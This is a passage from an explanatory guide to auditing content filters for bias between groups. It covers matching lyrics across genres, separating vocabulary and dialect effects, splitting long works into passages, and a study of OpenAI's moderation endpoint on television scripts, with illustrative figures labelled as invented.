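Mozer and colleagues conclude that two bands gave poor matches and three gave too few, but the two methods also used different numbers of topics, which may explain part of the difference. Simple word counts did better than either method, and better than the study's Word2Vec embeddings, an early type. The researchers also trained a model to predict the ratings from the distances, and its predictions for a new set of pairs correlated at 0.94 with human ratings.

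These rankings may not hold for songs. Two news articles about the same plane crash share names and flight numbers, which word counts pick up well, while two songs about jealousy may share almost no nouns. Mozer and colleagues urge researchers to run their own tests. In the hip-hop and country audit, readers could rate how similar the matched songs are in story and in violence, with some randomly chosen pairs mixed in. If they rate the matched pairs little higher than the random ones, the matching has failed, even if the measured distances are small.

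Reading the matched pairs can also reveal problems that average ratings hide. In another part of their study, Roberts and colleagues matched posts that censors had removed from the Chinese social network Weibo with similar posts that had stayed up. One removed post described restaurant owners in Shifang refusing to serve the police after a protest. Its match was an announcement that the city had cancelled the industrial project that had prompted the protest. Both posts concern the same events, but a censor would have good reason to treat them differently.

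### The closest published studies

A brief search of research papers about songs found no published audit that matches whole works in this way and compares how a filter treats them. The search did not cover books or films, so such an audit may exist.

An audit pairs similar works from different groups and then checks whether the filter treated them differently. The Weibo study is close to this, but Roberts and colleagues chose pairs that the censors had already treated differently, to learn what happened to the writers afterwards. Writers whose posts the censors had removed were more likely to be censored again. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) matches whole papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, where reviewers, not a filter, made the decisions.

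### Checking the balance

After matching, the auditor checks whether the two groups now resemble each other. The usual measure for each feature is the standardised difference, which Wan defines as the difference between the group means divided by a pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean for hip-hop − mean for country) ÷ √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two genres. For violent acts before matching, d = (1.7 − 0.6) ÷ √((1.3² + 0.9²) ÷ 2) = 0.98. The table gives the results for the invented audit, which ended with 150 pairs. Standard deviations are in brackets.

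| Illustrative figures | Hip-hop before | Country before | d before | Hip-hop after | Country after | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2008 (8) | 2004 (10) | 0.44 | 2007.1 | 2006.6 | 0.06 |
| Highest chart position | 41 (27) | 52 (26) | −0.42 | 46 | 47 | −0.04 |
| Length in words | 520 (160) | 270 (80) | 1.98 | 352 | 331 | 0.17 |
| Songs about love | 25% | 50% | −0.53 | 40% | 40% | 0.00 |
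| Violent acts narrated | 1.7 (1.3) | 0.6 (0.9) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The "after" column uses the same standard deviations as the "before" column, as Stuart advises. Otherwise a change in how much the songs vary could look like a change in balance.

The match on length is doubtful because the difference of 0.17 exceeds 0.1, which Wan gives as a common rule of thumb for the largest acceptable difference. Stuart reports a looser limit of 0.25 for studies that then adjust for the remaining differences with regression, provided the variances in the two groups are within a factor of two of each other. The auditor could accept the pairs and adjust for length, or require closer lengths and lose more songs.

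A significance test is a poor way to check the balance between matched groups of songs. The test becomes less likely to detect a difference as the sample shrinks, so an auditor could seem to improve the balance just by discarding songs at random.

Two groups can also have equal averages on each feature but differ in how the features combine. If the violent songs are long in one genre and short in the other, violence and length may each balance overall while the violent songs remain poorly matched. It helps to repeat the table within each theme and to check features that the matching did not use. Roberts and colleagues check whether the individual words that best distinguished the groups before matching appear equally often in both groups afterward.

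### Songs without a partner

The 150 pairs leave out 250 of the 400 hip-hop songs. These songs average about 620 words and 2.15 narrated violent acts, and the sample contains few country songs like them. Suppose the auditor runs the filter on the whole sample and gets these results.

| Illustrative figures | Songs | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop with a partner | 150 | 18 | 12% |
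| Country with a partner | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Hip-hop without a partner | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| Country without a partner | 450 | 24 | 5% |

Across all the songs, the filter wrongly flags 23 percent of hip-hop and 6 percent of country, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among the matched songs the gap is 4 points, and with so few flags even that could be chance (see "How many works an audit needs"). The matched result describes only the overlap between the genres, which here means fairly short hip-hop songs with little violence. Four-fifths of the wrong flags on hip-hop fell on songs outside that overlap, so it would be a mistake to report that matching explained most of the gap.

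The filter may flag those songs because they are long and violent, in which case it might flag similar country songs just as often. Or it may react to something typical of hip-hop. This sample has too few comparable country songs to tell which explanation is right. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from country songs that are shorter or less violent.

Real genres may overlap little on some topics. *Tuning Into Bias* (2024) used a program to sort song lyrics into topics, and rap accounted for 89.2 percent of the songs in a topic whose leading words were a racial slur and a sexist insult. An auditor would struggle to find country songs to match with those rap songs. Matching tends to remove the most contested material in other fields too. In one set of Weibo posts, those that remained after matching were less likely than the full set to discuss human rights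 lawyers or central politics.

An auditor should report how many works each group lost in matching and how often the filter flagged those works. Stuart suggests describing the excluded cases by one or two features where possible. A reader learns much more from "hip-hop songs of under 450 words with at most two violent acts" than from "songs with propensity scores below 0.8".

### Features that hide the gap

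Matching on more features does not always make a comparison fairer. If the auditor also matched songs on the filter's own violence score, both songs in every pair would have nearly the same score, so the filter would nearly always flag both or neither. The gap in flag rates would vanish even if the filter gave hip-hop higher scores for identical content.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias. They illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 US Supreme Court case that set out the doctrine of disparate impact. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A statistician who compared Black employees only with white employees of the same education would have found a smaller racial gap,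 or none, even though the diploma requirement was the policy in dispute.

Biased ratings distort an audit in a similar way but are harder to notice. Suppose raters score violence from 0 to 10 and give hip-hop one point more than country for the same content. If a hip-hop song and a country song are both rated 3, the hip-hop song should have been rated 2. A filter with the same bias as the raters will treat the two songs alike and appear fair. An unbiased filter will treat the country song more harshly and appear biased against country.

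Human ratings used to match works can be biased. People in the label experiments judged the same lyrics more harshly when they believed them to be rap. The invented audit therefore counts violent acts rather than rating how violent a song feels, although readers may disagree about what counts as an act. Matching on Spotify's explicit flag is riskier because Sticco found no public criteria for it. Automatic measures can also be biased. Fell and colleagues also tested their list of words typical of songs labelled explicit as a detector, so if the labels are harsher on rap, the detector's results will be too.

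Jung and colleagues account for many features without assuming that every difference in them justifies a disparity. They first estimate each case's risk from all available information, then compare groups at equal risk. Using data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, they estimated each person's probability of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk, and the disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that controlled for every available feature.

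For songs, the risk would be the probability that a panel finds a violation of the filter's policy. The auditor would estimate this risk from all the features and compare hip-hop songs with country songs of similar estimated risk, including those the panel rejected. But a panel's verdict is another human judgement, unlike a police search, which shows whether a person had a weapon. If the panel is harsher on hip-hop, its verdicts would again hide some of the filter's bias.

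## Separating vocabulary from group

The matched hip-hop and country songs were similar in theme and violence, but not necessarily in swearing or slang. Matching on vocabulary as well would probably shrink the gap, and people disagree about whether the smaller gap would be a fairer measure. An auditor can split the gap into a part due to different vocabulary and a part that remains among songs with similar vocabulary.

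Suppose the reference standard accepts every song in a sample, and half of group A's songs and a tenth of group B's contain strong profanity.

| Illustrative figures | Share of A's songs | Share of B's songs | Flagged in A | Flagged in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong profanity | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| No strong profanity | 50% | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| All songs | 100% | 100% | 35% | 9.5% |

The raw gap is 25.5 percentage points. It splits as follows:

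different mix of songs: (0.5 − 0.1) × (60 − 10) = 20 points

similar vocabulary: 0.1 × (60 − 50) + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 5.5 points

If only a tenth of A's songs were profane, and the filter's flag rates for A's profane and non-profane songs each stayed the same, it would flag 15 percent of A's songs instead of 35. That is still 5.5 points above B's 9.5 percent.

How much of the gap profanity explains depends on which group the auditor adjusts. If B's songs had A's share of profanity, B's rate would rise to 27.5 percent, so the difference in profanity would account for 18 points of the gap and 7.5 would remain. An auditor should choose one adjustment in advance or report both.

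This arithmetic does not show that swear words caused 20 points of the gap, because profane songs may also be more violent, and the filter may have reacted to the violence.

### Swear words and reclaimed slurs

Some filters react strongly to swearing itself. Surge AI, a company that sells labelled data, collected 500 social media posts that contained profanity but were not toxic, many of them enthusiastic. Perspective gave 61 percent of the posts a toxicity score above 0.9. One post praising a Britney Spears album scored 0.93, and 0.25 with the swear words removed. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that other people's labels are poor, but it published the posts so others could check them.

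In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) distinguished three kinds of word that can trigger a classifier. They trained a language model on one of the tweet collections that Davidson and colleagues had examined, then measured the model's false positive rate on test tweets containing each kind of word.

| Kind of word | Test tweets | False positive rate |
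|---|---|---|
| Neutral words for minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim" | 602 | 10% |
| Slurs and outdated terms for minorities, including reclaimed slurs | 553 | 86% |
| Other swear words | 3,236 | 65% |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility. The 86 percent rate is based on very few tweets. The rates for the models that the researchers tested differ by multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that annotators accepted only about 14 of the 553 tweets. If annotators rejected some tweets that used a slur in its reclaimed sense, the rate leaves out the tweets that an auditor would most want to examine.

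The n-word figures from Twitter showed that a reclaimed slur can burden a group even if a filter treats every use alike. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a word, the gaps between groups usually narrowed, but they could also widen in relative terms. One of their classifiers labelled 11.1 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 6.1 percent of white-aligned ones as hate speech, a ratio of 1.8. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the rates were 7.4 and 2.7 percent, a ratio of 2.7. The classifier labelled nearly all the rest of these tweets as abusive, so the difference would matter only on a platform that punished hate speech more severely than abuse.

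### Replacing words and scoring again

A more direct test is to replace the suspect words and run the filter again. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, trained two classifiers on different collections of labelled tweets and applied them to 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had rated as very likely AAE. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning and classified those tweets again.

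| Classifier and label | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| First: hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Second: abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Second: hate speech | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly mattered, but the reworded tweets were still more than twice as likely as AAE tweets in general to count as offensive or abusive. Some profanity may have survived the editing. In a manual check of 50 reworded tweets, 78 percent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The classifiers may also have penalised other language in the tweets. The experiment included no tweets in standard English, so it cannot show how much swearing contributes to any gap between dialects.

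Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*. They confirmed that rewording made the negative labels less common, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement words. An auditor should therefore publish the full list of replacements and try at least one alternative.

The auditor can score three versions of each song's lyrics: the original, one with the suspect words replaced, and one with the same number of harmless words replaced. The third version shows how much editing alone changes the result. If the gap between groups falls from 25.5 to 12 points in the second version but stays near 25 in the third, roughly half the gap depends on the suspect words. Ordinary words make better replacements than asterisks because a filter may have learned that asterisks stand for profanity.

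### Dialect words and grammar

Harris and colleagues also tested grammar by searching the AAE tweets for phrases typical of four kinds of grammatical feature, such as "he be" for a habitual action. For each kind, the first classifier labeled between 25 and 29 percent of the tweets offensive, about the same as the 28.5 percent for all the tweets. They concluded that these features had little effect.

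That conclusion needs a different comparison, because both sets of tweets were in AAE, and those without the listed phrases probably had other features of the dialect. The smallest category also had only 138 tweets. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing AAE grammar directly with its standard English equivalent, which an auditor can do by rewriting passages from one dialect in the other.

Speakers of AAE often attach "ass" to an adjective for emphasis, where a standard English speaker might say "very". A profanity list counts this as swearing, but it is also part of AAE grammar. Harris and colleagues replaced "ass" with "butt", which removes the swear word but makes the sentence odd.

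Making a classifier less sensitive to known dialect markers may do little to reduce racial disparities in what it flags. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The original model flagged 12.6 percent of tweets by African Americans and 7.2 percent of those by white people. A version trained to rely less on dialect flagged 12.6 and 7.5 percent.

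Changing the training labels worked better. The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite AAE tweets in English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged its rewrite harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. A model trained on the new labels flagged 10.6 and 6.9 percent, the smallest gap of any version. These rates count both correct and incorrect flags, so errors may not explain the whole remaining gap.

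### Rare words

Word frequency can distort a measurement regardless of what the words mean. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) studied a common bias measure based on word embeddings. It compares a word's similarity to female words, such as "she" and "daughter", with its similarity to male ones. When they applied it to English Wikipedia, common words tended to appear male.

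They then shuffled all of Wikipedia's words at random, which preserved each word's frequency but destroyed its context. Common words still scored as male on the measure, even though shuffling had removed any real association with gender. This is probably because "he" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million. A simpler measure, based on how often words occur near each other, did not depend clearly on frequency.

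van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found the same problem with race. Using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, they measured how strongly each area's tweets associated typically Black names with unpleasant words. The results correlated at 0.23 with average scores on a psychological test of implicit racial bias. The association was still 0.22 after they controlled for poverty, education, population and region. But when they controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, it fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The measure had mostly detected how rare the names were.

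These studies are a reason not to use the bias measures they tested to decide whether one group's lyrics are more hostile or negative. A group whose vocabulary is rarer in the training text could appear more negative for that reason alone. Because the studies tested bias measures rather than content filters, they do not show that filters flag rare words.

Language models often split rare words into several tokens, so these words can also reach a filter in a different form. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested how 12 tokenizers (the programs that split text) divided first names. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47 percent of white-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18 percent of Black-associated names. Frequency and length explained only part of this gap, since a Black-associated name still had 0.42 times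 the odds of a white-associated name of being a single token after the researchers controlled for both and for gender.

The number of tokens in a name does not fully explain why models treat names differently. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that differences between demographic groups remained strong among names with the same number of tokens. An auditor who changes the names of a story's characters should still choose names that the filter splits into the same number of tokens, to rule out token count as the cause of any difference.

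To control for rarity in whole works, auditors should measure word frequency on a logarithmic scale. Of the 222,144 words that Valentini and colleagues studied, more than half appeared between 100 and about 316 times, while 117 appeared over a million times. If an auditor averaged the raw frequencies of a song's words, a few words such as "the" would determine the result. With

log frequency = log₁₀(occurrences per million words)

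a word that occurs 1,000 times per million scores 3 and one that occurs once per million scores 0. The auditor can then average the scores of the different words in each song.

A word's measured frequency depends on the reference text. "Homie" is probably much rarer in Wikipedia than in song lyrics, so a frequency count based on Wikipedia would partly measure how far a song's language is from an encyclopedia's. The filter's own training text would be the best reference, but companies rarely publish it. An auditor can instead use two different references and check whether the results agree.

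### Finding the words that distinguish two groups

An auditor can compare the groups' complete vocabularies instead of guessing which words matter. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used US Senate speeches on abortion to show that simple comparisons give poor results. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put common words such as "to" and "the" near the top of the lists of distinctive words. Ratios favoured obscure words that one party had used a few times and the other never. Deleting very common words in advance is a poor remedy because a standard list would remove "her", which matters in a debate on abortion.

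Monroe and colleagues recommend a log-odds ratio with a prior, which here means an expected number of uses added to the real counts. Let a and b be the number of times a word appears in each group's songs, and A and B the total numbers of words. Let p be the word's expected count, taken from a large general collection of lyrics, and P the sum of these expected counts for all words:

δ = log[(a + p) ÷ (A + P − a − p)] − log[(b + p) ÷ (B + P − b − p)]

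variance of δ ≈ 1 ÷ (a + p) + 1 ÷ (b + p)

z = δ ÷ √variance

The z-score is large only if the groups use a word at different rates and the word is common enough for the difference to be reliable. The next table applies the method to invented counts for 208,000 words of hip-hop and 162,000 words of country, with a prior of 10,000 words.

| Word | Hip-hop uses | Country uses | Difference per 10,000 words | Odds ratio without prior | z |
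|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,240 | 4,941 | −5.0 | 0.98 | −0.9 |
| homie | 104 | 2 | 4.9 | 40.5 | 5.7 |
| tambourine | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 1.0 |

The simple difference ranks "the" first and the odds ratio ranks "tambourine" first. Only the z-score picks out "homie". (The expected counts are 300 for "the", 1 for "homie" and 0.1 for "tambourine".)

The formula treats each use of a word as separate evidence, so one song's chorus that repeats "tambourine" 60 times could make the word look typical of the whole genre. Counting the songs that contain each word, instead of every use, avoids this.

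The auditor can then use the same method to compare acceptable songs that the filter flagged with those it passed. Words typical of both group A and the flagged songs are good candidates for the replacement test, but they may not be what triggers the filter. For example, "homie" may appear on both lists only because it often occurs in the same songs as swear words.

### When a profanity list measures genre

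Fell and colleagues used a program to build a list of 32 "explicit" words from about 179,000 English lyrics, 17,000 of which Deezer had labelled explicit. The list included the harmless words "holla", "homie" and "rapper". Its rap-specific terms included words for guns, such as "glock" and "gat", and for crime or drugs, such as "thug" and "blunt".

The list nevertheless worked well by the usual standard. Checking whether a song contained any of the 32 words achieved an F-score of 77.3 (a combined measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect), compared with 77.7 for BERT, a far more complex language model. But the test used the same kind of label that had produced the list, so it could not show that the list partly detected rap.

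Using such a list to control for profanity could hide a filter's bias. In the opening example, suppose that 40 percent of A's songs without strong profanity contain "homie", while none of B's songs do. The filter flags 19 percent of those "homie" songs and 4 percent of A's other songs without strong profanity, so the average for the two sets is still 10 percent. An auditor who relies on the list counts the "homie" songs as profane. The remaining gap among songs with supposedly similar vocabulary then falls from 5.5 points to −1.1, so the filter appears to favour group A slightly even though it penalises a harmless word that only group A uses.

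A list can also leave out swear words. Harris and colleagues started with the swear words in LIWC, a widely used dictionary of categorized words, but it lacked many that are common in AAE, so they had to add more. If an auditor's list misses some of group A's profanity, the auditor will wrongly attribute the effect of the missing words to the filter's treatment of similar songs. Someone who knows the dialect should check the list for both kinds of error before the auditor runs the filter.

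Counting a song simply as profane or clean also treats one mild swear word like fifty strong ones. In *Raply*, Bendali, Ferroum and colleagues (2024) scored rap lyrics with a list of more than 1,600 profanities, each of which five people had rated for severity from 1 to 3:

line score = sum of the severity ratings in the line ÷ number of words in the line

song score = average of the line scores

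For example, an eight-word line with one word rated 2 scores 0.25. A 40-line song with eight such lines and no other profanity scores 0.05. The researchers excluded songs that scored above 0.05 from a cleaner collection.

The score is more informative than a yes-or-no measure, but the severity ratings do not account for who is speaking. The list gives most racial slurs the maximum rating, so a friendly use of a reclaimed slur counts the same as a racist attack. Auditors should therefore record reclaimed slurs separately from other profanity.

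### Regression with lexical features

Regression can account for several features of vocabulary at once. For acceptable songs, an auditor might estimate:

log(f ÷ (1 − f)) = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × profanity + b₃ × reclaimed slurs + b₄ × log frequency + b₅ × dialect + b₆ × length

Here f is the probability that the filter flags the song, group is 1 for A and 0 for B, and b₁ measures the gap between the groups for songs with the same measured vocabulary and length. In the opening example, the odds of a flag are 5.1 times as high for A as for B when the regression includes only group. They are 1.5 times as high among profane songs and 2.1 times as high among the others. A single b₁ can't represent both of these ratios, so the auditor should add a term for the interaction between group and profanity.

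Regression works badly when group and vocabulary almost coincide. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) met this problem in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* when they tried to train classifiers to ignore African American English (AAE). In one collection, annotators had labelled 97 percent of the AAE test tweets toxic, which left only 49 non-toxic tweets for measuring false positives. The method did not reduce the false positive rate in that collection, but it did in another, where 71 percent of the AAE tweets were labelled toxic. They also found that they could not remove all information about dialect without making the classifier worse at detecting hate speech.

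If nearly all of group A's songs contain dialect words and none of group B's do, a regression would have to extrapolate to separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of group. The auditor can spot this problem before fitting any model by tabulating how many songs from each group have each combination of features.

### Should an audit control for vocabulary?

The case for controlling for vocabulary is that words are part of a work's content, and a filter's operator may have good reason to restrict some of them. Surge AI, despite its criticism of Perspective, accepts that parents may want to keep all swearing from their children, whatever its tone. If two groups use profanity at different rates, a filter that blocks all swearing will flag their works at different rates even if it makes no errors. The raw gap alone would not distinguish this filter from one that penalised group A for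 identical language.

The argument against removing the effect of vocabulary is that filters often burden a group through its vocabulary. Membership of a group makes certain words more likely, and those words lead to flags, so statisticians call vocabulary a mediator. Removing its effect would be like comparing only employees with the same diploma in the *Griggs* case. A technical explanation also does not excuse the outcome. *Nichelle and Nancy* notes that even if tokens were the main cause of unequal treatment, finding this out would not resolve the fairness concern.

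Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case. Waseem and colleagues argued in 2018 that it was problematic ever to class the form of the n-word common in African American English as offensive, because its speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agree that a platform should not penalise African Americans for using the word, but object that this doesn't settle what to do when a white user directs it at a Black user. A text filter usually doesn't know who is speaking to whom, so it will make errors whether it always classes the word as offensive or never does.

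Part of the disagreement is over what "racial bias" means. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, observes that studies of African American English don't all use the term in the same way. Two auditors could test the same filter on the same songs, report gaps of 25.5 and 5.5 points, and both be right. The first figure measures how much more often the filter wrongly flags group A's songs. The second measures how differently it treats songs from different groups when their vocabulary is similar.

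An auditor should report both the raw figure and the figure adjusted for vocabulary, with the list of words used in the adjustment. The raw figure still needs a fair sample. If group A's songs came mostly from rap battles and group B's from radio playlists, some of the difference in swearing would come from how the auditor chose the songs, so vocabulary would be partly a confound. Better sampling would fix this, but controlling for every swear word would also remove real differences between the groups' music.

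If the filter's policy openly forbids strong profanity and the auditor adopts that policy as the reference standard, the profane songs no longer count as acceptable works, so flagging them is not an error. The false positive rates are then 10 and 5 percent. Critics can still object that the policy burdens group A.

The two figures also correspond to different remedies. Retraining the filter to treat A's songs exactly as it now treats B's songs with similar vocabulary would leave a gap of 18 points, because A's songs would still contain more profanity. Making the filter flag acceptable songs with profanity no more often than those without it would instead reduce the gap to 5 points.

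## Running songs, scripts and books through a filter

After choosing the works and deciding how to compare them, the auditor cleans each text and splits it into passages, because many filters cannot take a whole novel at once. The auditor then runs every passage through the filter, repeats some requests and combines the scores into one result for each work. A careless choice at any of these steps can create a gap between groups or hide one.

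### Cleaning and splitting

Cleaning removes whatever is not part of the work. A page of lyrics may contain advertisements, and a book file may include page numbers, a copyright notice and a chapter from the author's next novel. The auditor must decide whether to keep a script's stage directions, because the audience never hears "he stabs her again" but a filter will score it. One transcriber writes out a chorus four times and another writes it once followed by "x4", so two copies of the same song can differ greatly in length. The auditor should pick one convention and apply it to both groups. Dialect spellings should stay as they are, because changing the spelling alone can change the score.

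Before splitting anything, the auditor should find out how much text the filter processes, since it may ignore the end of a long text, as Perspective did. A simple test is to add an obviously abusive sentence to the end of a long harmless text. If the score does not move, the filter has probably ignored the end. (A limit counted in tokens also cuts off some languages sooner than others; see "How many works an audit needs".)

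The best place to cut a text is at a chapter, scene or stanza break close to the target length. A cut mid-scene can separate a threat from the line that reveals it as a joke. Overlapping the passages reduces this problem, but it creates more passages, and each extra one is another chance for a false flag.

### Why long works collect more flags

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable 500-word passages, and its mistakes on different passages are independent. The chance that a work of n passages gets at least one false flag is:

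1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

| Illustrative work | Words | Passages | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 500 | 1 | 1% |
| Television script | 12,000 | 24 | 21% |
| Short novel | 60,000 | 120 | 70% |
| Novel | 80,000 | 160 | 80% |
| Long novel | 100,000 | 200 | 87% |

If one flagged passage is enough to block a book, a filter that wrongly flags 1 in 100 acceptable passages will block four out of five acceptable 80,000-word novels. Length can also create a gap between groups. If one group's novels had 60,000 words and another's had 100,000, their false positive rates would be 70 and 87 percent, even though the filter treated every passage alike. To keep the rate for 80,000-word novels to 1 percent, the filter could wrongly flag only about one passage in 16,000.

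Real mistakes tend to cluster in certain works. A filter that reacts to battle scenes may make many mistakes in a war novel and none in a comedy of manners. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 percent of the passages in a tenth of the novels, and none in the rest. The average is still 1 percent of passages, but only about 10 percent of the 80,000-word novels get a false flag. An auditor should therefore count the flagged works directly rather than infer the number from the passage rate.

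### Maximum, mean or share

Three common rules turn passage scores into a result for the whole work. A maximum rule flags the work if any passage scores above the threshold. A mean rule flags it if the average score is above the threshold. A share rule flags it if more than a set share of its passages, say 5 percent, score above the threshold. The table applies these rules to four invented works with a threshold of 0.70.

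| Work | Passages and scores | Maximum | Mean | Share above 0.70 | Rules that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 1 at 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 100% | All three |
| Novel with one brutal scene | 1 at 0.95, 159 at 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.6% | Maximum |
| Violent thriller | 40 at 0.80, 120 at 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 25% | Maximum and share |
| Bleak novel | 160 at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% | None |

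The maximum rule penalises long works, as the 1 percent example showed. The mean rule has the opposite weakness. Quiet chapters dilute violent ones, so even the thriller passes. The share rule depends less on length but works badly for short texts. A one-passage song can only score 0 or 100 percent, so a song barely over the threshold fails while a novel with a far more brutal scene passes.

The auditor should use the operator's own rule if it is known. A chatbot that checks each reply separately is in effect using the maximum rule, because one blocked chapter interrupts the novel. If nobody outside the company knows the operator's rule, the auditor can report the gap under all three rules.

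Auditors can also draw the same number of passages from every work. With ten passages each and a 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least one false flag is about 10 percent, whether the work is a novella or a saga. This removes the effect of length, but it no longer estimates how often the filter would block a complete book.

### One hundred television shows

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) describes the first audit of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores text in 11 categories and reports whether it violates the company's policy. The models and endpoint version it tested are now obsolete, but the study shows most of the steps and pitfalls of auditing a filter with scripts.

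The researchers began the project during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which AI was a major issue. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write as well as professionals. It often refused to write a script, so they studied the refusals and flags instead.

They took IMDb's 2019 list of the 100 most-watched television shows and collected 3,309 synopses of the 1,392 episodes in the first seasons. These comprised 1,392 short synopses from IMDb, 1,389 medium ones from Wikipedia and 528 long ones by IMDb users. They also found 81 real scripts on public websites, one per show, and checked each against a synopsis. They then did the following:

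1. They replaced the names of characters and leading actors in the synopses with labels such as "Character A".
2. They asked GPT-3.5 to write two scripts from each synopsis, and GPT-4 to write one.
3. They sent the requests and the scripts to the moderation endpoint, 20 times for each generated script and 60 times for each real one.

| Scripts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
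| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

The endpoint flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG and 71 percent of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI allowed 13-year-olds to use its services. Violence was by far the highest-scoring category. *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow* had the most flagged GPT-3.5 scripts. All but *Game of Thrones* are superhero series with many fights.

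The real scripts were much longer than the generated ones, so the results don't show that the endpoint flags human writing more readily than machine writing. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words. In a pilot test, the generated ones averaged 576, even with the request that produced the longest scripts. A text 20 times as long has far more chances to contain something the endpoint flags. With the 1 percent error rate used above, length alone would produce false positive rates of about 21 percent for the real scripts and 2 percent for the generated ones.

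The content probably differed too. The endpoint flagged the requests containing long synopses more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, which suggests that GPT-4 toned the stories down. A fairer test would split the real scripts into passages of about 576 words and compare them with generated versions of the same scenes.

The flag rate also rises sharply when one flagged script is enough to count a whole episode or show as flagged. The endpoint flagged 18.6 percent of the GPT-3.5 scripts, but 46.6 percent of episodes and 96 percent of shows had at least one flagged script. The episode rate was lower for GPT-4, at 35.4 percent, partly because each episode had half as many GPT-4 scripts.

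Mahomed and colleagues also looked for differences between groups, using tags that IMDb users had added to episodes. Episodes tagged for female nudity, for instance, scored higher for sexual content than those tagged for male nudity. But few episodes had any given tag, and the researchers did not consider the results definitive.

### Repeating the same request

The endpoint could score the same text differently from one call to the next. To decide how many calls to make, the researchers submitted one generated *Game of Thrones* script 100 times. The average scores and their variance began to settle after about 20 calls, and 40 to 60 seemed enough for stable results. One script is weak evidence about others, since a text close to the threshold may need many more calls than one far from it.

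The number of calls can also bias a comparison. In their pilot test, the researchers counted a script as flagged if at least one of its 20 calls produced a flag. Under that rule, a script with a 5 percent chance of a flag on each call would count as flagged 64 percent of the time after 20 calls and 95 percent of the time after 60. The real scripts had 60 calls each, so if the researchers used the same rule for the published percentages, it made the real scripts look worse.

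An auditor should run the texts in both groups through the filter the same number of times and record the share of runs that flagged each text. Writers usually submit a text once, so the average of these shares estimates how often their submissions would be flagged. Running one script more times makes its result more precise but adds no information about other scripts.

### Working out a filter's thresholds

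OpenAI's endpoint returned scores and flags, but not the thresholds at which a score led to a flag. The researchers worked out the thresholds from 269,578 results. Each category's threshold must lie between the highest score that was not flagged and the lowest score that was. The table shows five of the 11 categories.

| Category | Highest score without a flag | Lowest score with a flag |
|---|---|---|
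| Violence | 0.619996 | 0.620002 |
| Sexual content | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| Harassment | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hate | 0.338 | 0.566 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The threshold for violence was almost certainly 0.62. The range for hate is wide because no text in the sample scored between 0.338 and 0.566. The method assumes that each category has one fixed threshold. If that were false, some unflagged texts would probably have scored higher than flagged ones, but this did not happen in any category.

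Raw scores are hard to compare when thresholds differ this much. A text could score 0.50 for violence and 0.02 for self-harm instructions, and the endpoint would flag it only for self-harm. Proebsting and colleagues represented each text by its highest category score, here the violence score. Mahomed and colleagues instead divided each score by the highest unflagged score in that category, so a result above 1 should mean a flag. This works well for violence and less well for hate. A hate score of 0.45 becomes 1.33, but the endpoint might not flag it, because the true threshold could be 0.50.

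Recovered thresholds also go out of date. Within weeks of the audit, OpenAI replaced the endpoint's model with a new version that behaved quite differently in preliminary tests, and the researchers apparently could no longer run the old one.

### Famous works

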